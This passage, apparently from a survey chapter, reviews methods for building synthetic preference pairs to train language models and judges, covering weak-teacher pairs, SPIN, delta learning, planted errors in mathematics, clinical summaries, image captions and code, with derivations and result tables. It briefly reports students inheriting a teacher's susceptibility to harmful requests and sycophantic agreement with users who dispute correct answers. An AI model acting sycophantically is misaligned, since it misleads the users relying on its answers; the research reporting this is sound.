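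Constructed labels are more useful where judges miss the flaw. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested language models as judges of short stories. All of them preferred a full story to its first sentence at least 95% of the time, so constructed labels add little for pairs truncated that severely. When one of the stories answered a different prompt, the judges picked the story that matched the given prompt only 50% to 70% of the time. Judges like these would mislabel many altered-instruction pairs, while the procedure that made the pairs already labels most of them correctly.

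The newest successor to Self-Taught Evaluators, *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026), combines both kinds of label. It trains small judges to decide whether an answer meets a single criterion, such as being free of hallucinations. The method starts from answers that already have a yes-or-no label. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a degraded version of each answer that meets the criterion and a repaired version of each that fails, so the new version should get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two versions in both orders, and the method keeps the pair only if both verdicts match the intended label.

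They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on six criteria and measured its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Training on the original labels alone raised the average from 74.5 to 87.9, and adding the audited pairs raised it to 90.4. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of the large models they tested without training, scored 78.6, so most of Qwen3-8B's lead came from the original labels. Training on the pairs alone gave just 75.9, although those models were trained only to compare answers and were tested on rating single ones.

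An audit like this removes many false labels, but it also removes correctly labelled pairs that the auditor gets wrong. This loss matters little when a large model audits data for a small judge, which can still learn plenty from the remaining pairs. It matters more when a developer wants to improve the strongest judge available. The pairs where that judge disagrees with the constructed label include both wrongly labelled pairs and the ones it most needs to learn from, and telling them apart may take a person who knows the subject.

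## Answers from a weaker model

A designer can also use a weaker model instead of altering the text or the prompt. The weaker and stronger models answer the same question, and the designer labels the stronger model's answer as better without comparing the two answers. The order assumption is then that the stronger model gave the better answer to most of the questions.

### Early versions

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, ranked answers by assuming that larger models answer better than smaller ones, and that more and better example conversations in the prompt improve an answer. Five versions of LLaMA answered each question, and each answer took the rank of the version that wrote it. The top-ranked version had 30 billion parameters and three carefully written examples, and the bottom-ranked version had 7 billion and one plain example.

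These labels needed a lot of cleaning. The researchers dropped evasive answers and pairs in which the chosen answer was short and no longer than the rejected one. Without this filter, the reward model agreed with human preferences on 55.5% of test pairs, worse than the 59.4% for always picking the longer answer. The filter raised agreement to 65.2%.

A larger model could also do worse than a smaller one with better examples. In 160 comparisons with Alpaca-7B, the 7B LLaMA with carefully written examples won 52 times, while the 30B LLaMA with plain examples won 39 times. Kim and colleagues kept size and example quality from conflicting in their ranking by giving the better examples only to the largest model.

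*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents SPIN, a method in which the weaker model is the one being trained. The chosen answer is a demonstration from its fine-tuning data, and the rejected answer is the model's own. One prompt is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration suggests buses, with a disclaimer about having no current data, while the model's answer gives exact percentages.

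In SPIN, the improved model writes new rejected answers after each round of training. A 7B model's average benchmark score rose from 58.14 to 63.16, although further imitation of the same kind of demonstrations had stopped helping. Training reaches its optimum only when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the demonstrations, so SPIN can't be expected to surpass the demonstrations.

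### Two weak models and a stronger student

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can improve beyond the quality of the chosen answers. The "delta" is the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer is better in some useful way, a stronger model may learn from that difference and improve further in the same direction.

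The student in the main experiment was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8B model that had been trained on demonstrations but not yet on preferences. For about 265,000 prompts, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote all the chosen answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote all the rejected ones. No judge checked the answers. The comparison was Tülu 3's original preference data, which used answers from models of up to 72B and scores from GPT-4o that cost about $10,000. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks, on which the student averaged 57.2 before preference training.

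| Training pairs | Writer of the chosen answers | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several, mostly much stronger | 63.0 |

The best constructed pairs matched the original data with about 6% of the computation for writing answers. They averaged 0.4 points higher, but almost all of that lead comes from AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers. The recipe also worked on a second student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, whose score rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for its own judged data.

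The writers are weak on average, but their strength varies widely by subject. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen 3B scored 63.1 and the student only 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 after training could be ordinary learning from a better teacher. Instruction following is a clearer case of the student going beyond its teacher. Qwen 3B scored 64.0, and training raised the student from 71.3 to 78.6.

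In a preliminary test, Geng and colleagues took a public preference dataset and removed the answers from models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. DPO on the remaining pairs raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, while fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered the score to 56.1.

It also mattered which answers were labeled as preferred. The same Llama 8B improved to 64.3 when it was trained to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3B, and fell to 63.2 when the researchers swapped the labels. These differences are small, but an experiment that counted bold headings showed the same pattern with much larger differences.

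### How often the larger model does better

To check the size rule, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B, and it agreed with 80.5% of the labels. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size rule, so correcting the apparent errors did not help.

Agreement with a judge doesn't establish which answer is correct. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared labels based on model size with known answers. At most 24% of the pairs contained one right and one wrong answer, and in most of the others both were wrong. In the pairs with one right answer, the larger model gave it 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on agentic tasks, but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks.

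Correctness may not be the main thing the student learns. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8B model on four sets of mathematical pairs written by a 4B model, one for each combination of right or wrong chosen and rejected answers. All four sets raised accuracy from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even the one that preferred wrong answers to right ones. The student must have gained something other than a preference for correct results, perhaps from the way the solutions were laid out. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the labels were right.

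### Why the teachers' errors can cancel

Geng and colleagues prove that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. A question is a list x of d random numbers. The right answer is yes if the weighted sum ⟨θ*, x⟩ is positive and no otherwise, where θ* is a list of true weights. The student and both teachers have weights of their own, and the accuracy of each depends only on the angle between its weights and the true ones:

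accuracy = 1 − angle/180°.

Training makes the stronger teacher's answers more likely and the weaker teacher's less likely. With a simplified preference loss, the average step moves the student's weights in the direction

v = θ_c − θ_r,

where θ_c and θ_r are the weights of the stronger and the weaker teacher. All weights are scaled to length 1 here. Each teacher's weights have a part along θ* and an error e at right angles to it:

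θ_c = α_c θ* + e_c and θ_r = α_r θ* + e_r.

The number α is the cosine of the angle, which is larger for a better model. Subtracting gives

v = (α_c − α_r) θ* + (e_c − e_r).

The first part always points towards the truth, however bad the teachers are, because α_c is larger than α_r. The second part is the difference between their errors. If the student starts with cosine α₀ and error e₀, a small step along v improves it exactly when

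(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ ⟨e₀, e_c − e_r⟩.

The right side is large when the stronger teacher shares more of the student's error than the weaker teacher does. With many dimensions, random errors are nearly perpendicular, so the right side is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs satisfy the condition once d exceeds 2,000.

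The condition guarantees an improvement, but it may be tiny. If all three errors in this example are at right angles, the best point along v is 80.2% accurate. Training has to stop near that point, because a student that kept moving along v would end up at 57%, below both teachers.

If the teachers instead make similar errors, pointing in one direction that is still unrelated to the student's, most of the error cancels in the subtraction and the best accuracy along v is 87.4%. This is a good reason to take both teachers from one family, since models with similar designs and training data probably make similar mistakes. The theorem also applies to such teachers if they satisfy its condition. Only the result that most teacher pairs satisfy the condition assumes randomly drawn errors.

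### When models of one family break the condition

Errors that both teachers make to the same degree cancel in e_c − e_r, even if the student makes them too. But if a fault is worse in the larger model, the student can learn it, even when that model is better on average. For example, Qwen 3B is easier than Qwen 1.5B to trick into answering harmful requests, and the student trained on that pair also became easier to trick. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a similar effect for giving in to users who dispute a correct answer.

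The condition is also harder to meet when the student writes the chosen answers itself, as Llama 8B did in the test against its 3B sibling. Then e_c equals e₀, and the inequality becomes

α₀ ⟨e₀, e_r⟩ > α_r (1 − α₀²).

A student with 80% accuracy and a rejected model with 60% meet this condition only if the cosine between their errors is above about 0.24. The weaker model has to make some of the same mistakes as the student, so that training the student away from its answers corrects them. A smaller model from the same family may do this, but a weak model from another family may make unrelated mistakes, and training against its answers would then do little to correct the student's.

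Models from the same family may not make the same errors. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* tested ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to answer questions by searching. Training a Qwen3-8B student to prefer the 7B version's answers to the 3B version's lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a question-answering test. The paper suggests this happened because different language models simulated the search engine when the two versions were trained, so the versions faced tasks of different difficulty and learned different things. This explanation is untested, but it fits the theorem, in which errors that differ between the teachers don't cancel.

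### The size of the gap

Geng and colleagues also trained the Tülu student on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. The student's results improved as the gap between the two models' average scores grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen answers helped until the model that produced them was about as good as the student, and made little difference after that.

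Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse. During training on them, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. The DPO loss can still decrease when this happens, because it depends only on the difference between the two, which grows if the rejected answers' log-probabilities fall more. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does most harm when both answers are much better than the student's own, because the student then becomes less likely to write either of two good answers. Pairing the two strongest models available could therefore produce worse data than pairing a 3B model with a 1.5B model.

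### Whether the chosen answer sets a ceiling

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen answers largely determines the result and effectively limits it. This conclusion seems to contradict delta learning.

They trained the same Tülu student on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with several answers each. A reward model had sorted the answers into five levels of quality. When the rejected answer always came from the worst level, raising the chosen answer from the low level to the best increased the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. The score varied only between 33.6 and 36.5 when the chosen answer always came from the best level and the quality of the rejected answer changed.

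In the first comparison, improving the chosen answers also widened the gap in quality between them and the rejected answers, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points, and widening the gap with the same chosen answers added 0.8 to 1.4.

This is strong evidence about AlpacaEval 2 but much weaker evidence about other skills. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores varied by 1.8 points whether the researchers changed the chosen or the rejected answers. On instruction following, scores varied by 1.6 points when they changed the chosen answers and 1.4 points when they changed the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues averaged over many such tests, which may be one reason they saw less benefit from improving the chosen answers.

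The ceiling doesn't follow from Pan and colleagues' own theory. They show that, if the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is proportional to

π₀(y | x) · (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β),

where π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected answers, and π₀ is the student before training. They point out that with β = 1 and rejected answers from the student itself, this is exactly π_w, so the student can only match the chosen answers. But DPO usually uses a much smaller β.

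Suppose 60% of the chosen answers check their result, compared with 40% of the rejected answers and of the student's own. With β = 1, the best policy checks its result 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities is raised to the tenth power, and the best policy checks more than 99.9% of the time. Real training moves toward this optimum but stops well before it. DPO can exaggerate any difference between the chosen and rejected answers, so a student can surpass its teachers but can also pick up their faults in a stronger form.

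A ceiling is more plausible when the student keeps writing new rejected answers, as in SPIN. For any policy π, the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over its own answers is zero, because its probabilities add up to one. Early in training, DPO gives all pairs nearly equal weight, so the pushes away from the student's own answers roughly cancel, leaving the push towards the chosen answers, which is ordinary imitation.

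Pan and colleagues found almost no difference between DPO with fresh rejected answers and imitation of the chosen answers. On UltraFeedback, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 respectively on AlpacaEval 2. SPIN did better than further imitation, but its student had already trained on the demonstrations, so it had little left to learn from imitating them again.

### How bad the rejected answer should be

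Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied the rejected answer more finely in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. Each of four models wrote 200 answers to every prompt, and a reward model scored them. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent and corrected for length, when the chosen answer was the highest-scoring of the 200.

| Score of the rejected answer | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
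|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| One below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| At the mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| One above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| Two above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

All four models did best when the rejected answer scored two standard deviations below the mean. They did worst when the two answers in a pair had very close scores. Using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one also worked poorly, especially for Llama instruct. The answers in those pairs were easy to tell apart, but the model learned less from them. Training on them produced the lowest loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting.

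These were judged labels on a model's own answers, so the exact position doesn't carry over to answers from a weaker model, though the risk probably does. The smallest models in Geng and colleagues' experiments sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and Qwen 0.5B's rejected answers averaged 1,318 tokens, compared with 777 for the chosen answers from Qwen 1.5B. A student can learn from such pairs to avoid endless repetition, but it rarely makes that mistake anyway. Still, Geng and colleagues found only that wide gaps brought no further gain, and they didn't find harm, so the main drawback of using a very weak model may be wasted pairs.

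### Olmo 3 and the habits of two writers

Olmo 3 uses the method on a large scale, but not in its weak-teacher form. According to Blank and colleagues, the preference data for the 7B Instruct model contains 125,000 pairs in which the Qwen3-32B answer is preferred to the Qwen3-0.6B answer, another 125,000 pairs with answers drawn from a pool of 23 models and judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 longer conversations. Although Qwen3-32B is much larger than the student, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on the chosen answers made a model worse, while DPO on the pairs improved it.

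A later test on other students was much less favourable. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, kept the prompts of a judged dataset but had a single pair of models rewrite all the answers. Six students from 1.5B to 8B improved when trained on the judged data. When trained on pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, three got worse and the other three gained much less or nothing. OLMo 2 1B, the model the prompts were designed for, gained 4.8 points on the original data but lost an average of 0.1 points across several datasets that each used a single pair of models.

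The researchers blame the isolation assumption. Two models differ in their habits as well as their quality, and with one fixed pair the same habits always go with the same label. If the chosen writer uses some feature, such as bold text, in a share p_c of its answers and the rejected writer in a share p_r, a classifier that looks only at this feature is right with probability

1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2.

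If 70% of one model's responses and 20% of the other's contain bold text, a classifier that uses only this feature can label 75% of pairs correctly without any information about quality. Collecting more pairs doesn't lower this figure. The averages can also hide a stronger cue, for instance if one model uses more bold text in mathematics and the other uses more in coding.

Curci and colleagues found such cues in their data. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of its pairs. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only the answers' formatting, not their length, scored 83% at separating chosen from rejected answers for one pair of models and 100% for another. Guessing would score 50%. The students also learned to rank the single-pair data much more accurately than the judged data, without a matching gain on benchmarks. This fits the explanation, but the researchers didn't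 remove the cues and retrain, so they haven't shown that formatting caused the poor results.

The conflict with Geng and colleagues' results remains partly unresolved. In some of the newer pairs, such as Gemma 27B over 9B, both models are much stronger than the student, and Geng and colleagues had already found such pairs harmful in two cases. That strength gap can't explain the failure of Qwen3-4B over 0.6B. Differences in length may contribute, since the chosen answers in the earlier study's best pair were slightly shorter than the rejected ones. But the OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length difference and also did badly.

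Using answers from more models helped somewhat. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three levels by benchmark score and drew each pair of answers from two different levels, so no single trait always marked the better answer. The gain was 1.45 points for Qwen2 1.5B and 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B, up from averages of 0.55 and 0.82 when the answers came from a single pair of models. The gain rose slightly for a third student model and did not rise for Mistral 7B.

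All four still did worse than with the judged data. The nine-model version also loses much of the method's simplicity, because size no longer predicts quality across model families and the designer needs benchmark scores to rank the models. Once several models have answered every prompt, having a judge compare the answers is a small extra step.

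## Planting specific errors in a good answer

Editing a single answer avoids most of the unintended differences that arise when the two answers come from different models. The designer picks a type of error, edits a correct answer to include it, checks that the edit made the answer wrong, and trains on the original and the edited copy.

### One altered step

Suppose Mia buys three notebooks at $4 each and a pen for $2, and the question is how much change she gets from $20. A correct solution has three steps:

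1. The notebooks cost 3 × 4 = 12 dollars.
2. With the pen, the total is 12 + 2 = 14 dollars.
3. The change is 20 − 14 = 6 dollars.

To plant a calculation error, the designer changes the second step to "With the pen, the total is 12 + 2 = 15 dollars." If each word, number, symbol and punctuation mark counts as one token, 13 of the step's 14 tokens are the same in both versions. A program can confirm the error by adding 12 and 2. This check matters because some edits leave the step correct, such as swapping the two terms to get "2 + 12 = 14."

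When DPO trains on these two versions of the step, it compares little more than two tokens. Let p be the question, the first step and the second step up to the equals sign. As with a truncated pair, this shared opening cancels, and "dollars" is about equally likely after either number. What remains is approximately

L ≈ −log σ( β log(π(14 | p) / π₀(14 | p)) − β log(π(15 | p) / π₀(15 | p)) ).

The pair therefore trains the model exactly where the solution goes wrong, whereas two separately written solutions may differ in most of their words. But the loss can still fall if 14 and 15 both become less likely and a third number, such as 13, becomes more likely.

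### Self-edited mathematics

In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) built a training method called RISE, for error-injected self-editing, around such edits. They had GPT-4o classify the mistakes that Qwen2-7B-Instruct made on the MATH benchmark. About 75% were slips within a step, such as miscalculations, wrong substitutions and missing terms. Most of the others were misunderstandings of the problem or a concept.

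RISE samples several solutions to each problem from a model and keeps one with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer. It then prompts the same model to edit steps of the correct solution, introducing one of five types of error without mentioning it. Each edit changes about ten tokens, and RISE discards edits that change too much of the step. It doesn't check that the edited step is wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that changing any number or symbol in a solution makes it wrong. This is reasonable for most edits, but swapping two terms doesn't always introduce an error.

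The training data includes pairs of original and edited steps, as well as pairs of whole correct and incorrect solutions. An extra loss term raises the probability of the correct text whenever it falls below its level before training. This term guards against the problem with near-identical pairs, and it improved accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

| Training pairs | Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2-7B, MATH | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH |
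|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
| Sampled solutions only | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
| Edited steps only | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| Both | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |

Training on edited steps alone worked about as well as training on the model's real mistakes, which is good evidence that planted errors can be useful. Combining the two improved results further, but that gain is harder to interpret because the combined Qwen2 run had two pairs per problem instead of one. The extra pair probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since adding more edited pairs per problem lowered Qwen2's accuracy.

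The choice of error types mattered little. Qwen2 scored 59.7 on MATH when the prompt asked for any kind of error, compared with 59.9 for the five chosen types. Mixtures dominated by a single type scored between 58.6 and 59.0, so varying the errors seems to help more than choosing the types carefully.

Wrong substitutions and missing terms, which are errors of the planted types, became rarer after training with RISE but not after ordinary DPO on sampled solutions. Misunderstandings became more common with both methods. GPT-4o recorded only the first error in each solution, so part of this increase may come from solutions in which the model would previously have made a slip before the misunderstanding.

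These results are from 2024, and RISE added less to a newer model. With Qwen2.5-7B, RISE scored 75.06 on MATH and ordinary DPO scored 75.00, a difference of three problems out of 5,000. RISE also didn't help with much harder problems. Qwen2-72B solved four of 30 problems from the AIME competition both before and after RISE training, and Xu and colleagues explain that slips weren't the reason it failed on the rest.

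Some of the errors that Chi and Wang plant in their logical chains are steps whose conclusion may be true but doesn't follow. For example, "all dogs are mammals" and "Rex is a mammal" don't imply that Rex is a dog, even if he is one. A program that only tested whether the conclusion was true would miss this error. Their templates produce some errors far more often than others, so Chi and Wang adjusted the mix in their 20,000 training examples to keep the common errors from crowding out rarer ones, such as circular reasoning and missing premises.

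### Clinical summaries

Whether an edit introduces an error is harder to judge in medicine than in arithmetic. *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (2023) warns that corrupting summaries can fail to serve the purpose of factual training, because a few phrases in a discharge summary are crucial to the patient's care. Corrupting other phrases makes the text worse without teaching the model what matters medically.

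In *SYNFAC-EDIT*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) trace the idea of planting errors in summaries to Kryściński and colleagues, who in 2019 used simple rules to make faulty examples for training factual-consistency checkers. These checkers decide whether a summary agrees with its source. Mishra and colleagues replaced the rules with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model reads a clinical note and its reference summary, lists edits that would add unimportant information or remove important information, then applies them.

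A doctor and two medical students checked the edits for ten notes. They judged that 54% of GPT-4's edits and 33% of GPT-3.5's would make the summary less faithful. For GPT-4, this was true of 72% of omissions but only 35% of additions. The pairs therefore contain more missing facts than invented ones. This is a problem for the relevance assumption if the aim is to stop a model from inventing facts.

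The labels on whole summaries were much more reliable than the individual edits. Reviewers preferred the damaged summary to the original only about 7% of the time. A summary with several edits can be worse than the original even if some of the edits fail. For example, if each edit independently works 54% of the time, the chance that four edits all fail is about 4%.

Mishra and colleagues also tried the reverse, asking GPT-4 to improve summaries written by a small model and labelling the edited version as better. The reviewers preferred the edited version in only 27% of cases, so by their judgement most of these labels were wrong. Both figures are rough because they come from ten notes, but the difference between them is large.

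Training on the damaged summaries worked fairly well. Two medical students compared 50 summaries from each trained model with those from the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. They judged the DPO-trained version more accurate in 60% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 78% for GPT-2. A method called SALT, which lowers the probability only of words that appear in the damaged summary but not in the good one, raised Llama 2's figure to 74%. Training on the "improved" summaries helped GPT-2, but Llama 2 did much worse than it had with ordinary fine-tuning.

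### Planted hallucinations in image descriptions

Models that describe pictures often mention things that aren't there, particularly things that usually appear with what is there. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, had GPT-4V plant hallucinations in 17,000 correct answers. It added likely but absent objects, changed relationships between objects, or gave them the wrong attributes. For a picture of two men in a small boat with a television, the rejected description says the men have fishing poles.

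The POVID method also induces the trained model's own errors by adding noise to the picture. At each position, the model gets the noisy picture and the correct answer so far, and POVID adds the model's most likely next word to a second rejected answer. Given a moderately noisy picture of a knife and a plate, the model may write "fork" after "knife and", because forks usually go with knives. The noise can't be too strong, or the model starts describing pixels.

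The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The first measure is the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object, so lower is better. The second is the score on POPE, a test made up of questions about whether particular objects are in the picture.

| Rejected answers | Captions with absent objects | POPE score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.8 | 85.90 |
| Noisy pictures only | 50.4 | 85.19 |
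| Planted hallucinations only | 39.6 | 86.04 |
| Both | 31.8 | 86.90 |

Training against planted hallucinations reduced natural ones considerably, and more than training against errors provoked by noise. Combining the two worked best, which suggests that the planted errors didn't include some that the model makes on its own. POVID also did better on captions than DPO on a dataset of human corrections, after which 44.6% of captions still mentioned objects that weren't in the image.

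But the POPE scores hardly changed. A model can improve its captions by mentioning fewer doubtful objects without getting better at telling whether an object is there. This model probably didn't just write less, since its score for detailed descriptions on another benchmark rose from 53.4 to 60.1.

### Making replies worse or better

Degrading a good answer produces a pair in which the chosen answer is reliable but the rejected one has an artificial flaw. If the designer instead improves a weak answer, the flaw comes from a real writer or model. This makes the coverage assumption easier to meet, but the label is correct only if the repair worked.

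*Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026) used both approaches to train a reward model for tutors' replies to students' mistakes. In one conversation, a student answers 99 when asked for 6 × 9 + 2. A good reply might remind the student to multiply before adding, while "Very good try" doesn't point out that there is a mistake.

Claude Sonnet 4 made good replies worse in one respect at a time, for example by making them less clear or having them reveal the answer, and improved weaker replies in the same way. Two people checked about 126 pairs each and agreed with 97% and 92% of the labels. When the researchers asked strong language models to judge pairs of replies directly, the best single model agreed with people on only 66%. Those pairs were harder to judge because many were deliberately close in quality, but constructed labels were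 clearly useful here.

Petukhova and Kochmar started with 2,979 pairs ranked by existing annotations of the replies. They added one group of constructed pairs at a time and trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The table shows the model's accuracy on 414 pairs labelled by people. Without constructed pairs, its accuracy was 68%.

| Aspect changed | Good replies made worse | Weak replies improved |
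|---|---|---|
| Addressing the student's misconception | 71% | 74% |
| Clarity and coherence | 73% | 69% |
| Step-by-step guidance | 71% | 69% |

Over these three aspects, degradation averaged 72% and improvement 71%. With 414 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so neither direction was clearly better. Pairs in which Claude improved how a reply pointed out the student's mistake also reached 74%, but those in which it made a reply reveal the answer reached only 67%. The researchers' annotators thought a tutor should give the solution once hints have failed, so revealing it doesn't always make a reply worse.

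The two 74% results were the best of 14 combinations on the same test, so they are less impressive than they look. Adding the same groups to two larger models changed their accuracy by at most one point. Still, the improved replies clearly did better than the "improved" clinical summaries. Claude Sonnet 4 is newer than GPT-4, and repairing a tutor's reply probably takes less specialist knowledge than correcting a discharge summary.

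### From artificial distortions to real photographs

The coverage assumption came up in image-quality research years before it came up in research on language models. *RankIQA* (Liu, van de Weijer and Bagdanov, 2017) distorted photographs by different amounts, trained a network to rank the versions, and then fine-tuned it to predict absolute quality scores for single pictures. On the LIVE benchmark, the network did better than the best methods that could compare each picture with its undistorted original.

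*Exploiting Unlabeled Data in CNNs by Self-supervised Learning to Rank* (2019) shows that a model can learn something about flaws its training pairs don't contain. For the LIVE benchmark, it applied four common distortions, including blur and compression, at five strengths to 4,744 photographs. Another benchmark, TID2013, has 24 types of distortion, but the method could reproduce only 17. Training on those 17 also improved predictions for the other seven.

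But both benchmarks consist of artificial distortions. According to *Controllable List-wise Ranking for Universal No-reference Image Quality Assessment* (2019), real photographs contain complex mixtures of unknown distortions, while the operation that damaged an artificially distorted picture can often be identified. A phone picture taken at night may be blurred, grainy and badly compressed at once, and learning to rank pictures by blur alone doesn't prepare a model for that.

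*Image Quality Assessment* (2022) trained a network on synthetic examples of chromatic aberration (coloured fringes) and moiré (wavy patterns), and reported satisfactory accuracy on real examples of both. This result is encouraging but narrow, because each is a single well-understood defect that a program can simulate.

### Inserted bugs and natural bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) is a more direct test, because it scored the same critics separately on planted and natural errors. OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to write critiques that point out bugs in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had found it in a code review. They were also asked to make sure that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

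The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and these rankings trained a reward model for PPO. The preference labels still come from human judgment, but the planted bug gives the contractors something definite to look for. Contractors agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a known bug.

For the natural errors, McAleese and colleagues used faulty answers that a contractor had already caught during ordinary ChatGPT training, so the test did not include bugs that nobody had noticed. The natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find than the inserted ones.

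The training transferred imperfectly to natural bugs. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to those of human reviewers in more than 80% of comparisons on inserted bugs. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human reviewers' in 63% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's in 63% as well. Without an added search procedure, which samples 28 critiques and selects one by its reward score and number of comments, CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

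One would expect this from a failure of coverage. If a type of bug hardly ever appears in training, mentioning it is rarely rewarded and may look like a false alarm. The critic then learns not to report it, even if it could recognise the bug before training.

The planted bugs were somewhat unnatural, but their labels were clear, and training on them still helped. In automated evaluations with GPT-4, critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that contractors disagreed too much about critiques of unaltered code to train a good reward model.

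CriticGPT also found problems outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't about code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor who read the critique confirmed a serious one 24% of the time. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of the difference may come from the critiques persuading contractors.

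### Matching errors without matching the difficulty

McAleese and colleagues thought more natural planted errors might close the gap, but a later experiment suggests that making errors look natural may not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach three small models to notice and correct their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. In a fifth of the training solutions, they planted one to four errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

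They designed the errors by studying real mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit. To check that the planted errors matched natural ones, they took 100 natural multiplication errors from each model and generated 10,000 planted errors at the same point in each solution. The planted errors included the exact natural one in at least 95% of cases, which is nearly perfect coverage by the usual standard.

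The models still did much worse on natural errors, which came from versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. The table shows how often the models recognised an error.

| Model and task | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Recognising an error often wasn't enough to fix it. On multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones. It sometimes identified a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step. Overall accuracy rose by less than five points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for two models and not at all for the third.

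The likely reason is that natural errors don't occur at random. A model makes a mistake where its own calculation goes wrong, so it tends to get the same wrong result when it checks the step. Most planted errors fall on steps that the model can do correctly, so it detects them easily. Wu and colleagues had borrowed the idea from self-driving cars, which learn to steer back to the middle of the lane from artificially shifted camera views. A car half a metre left of centre has much the same view of the road however it got there, but a model has more trouble detecting a wrong sum if it made the mistake itself.

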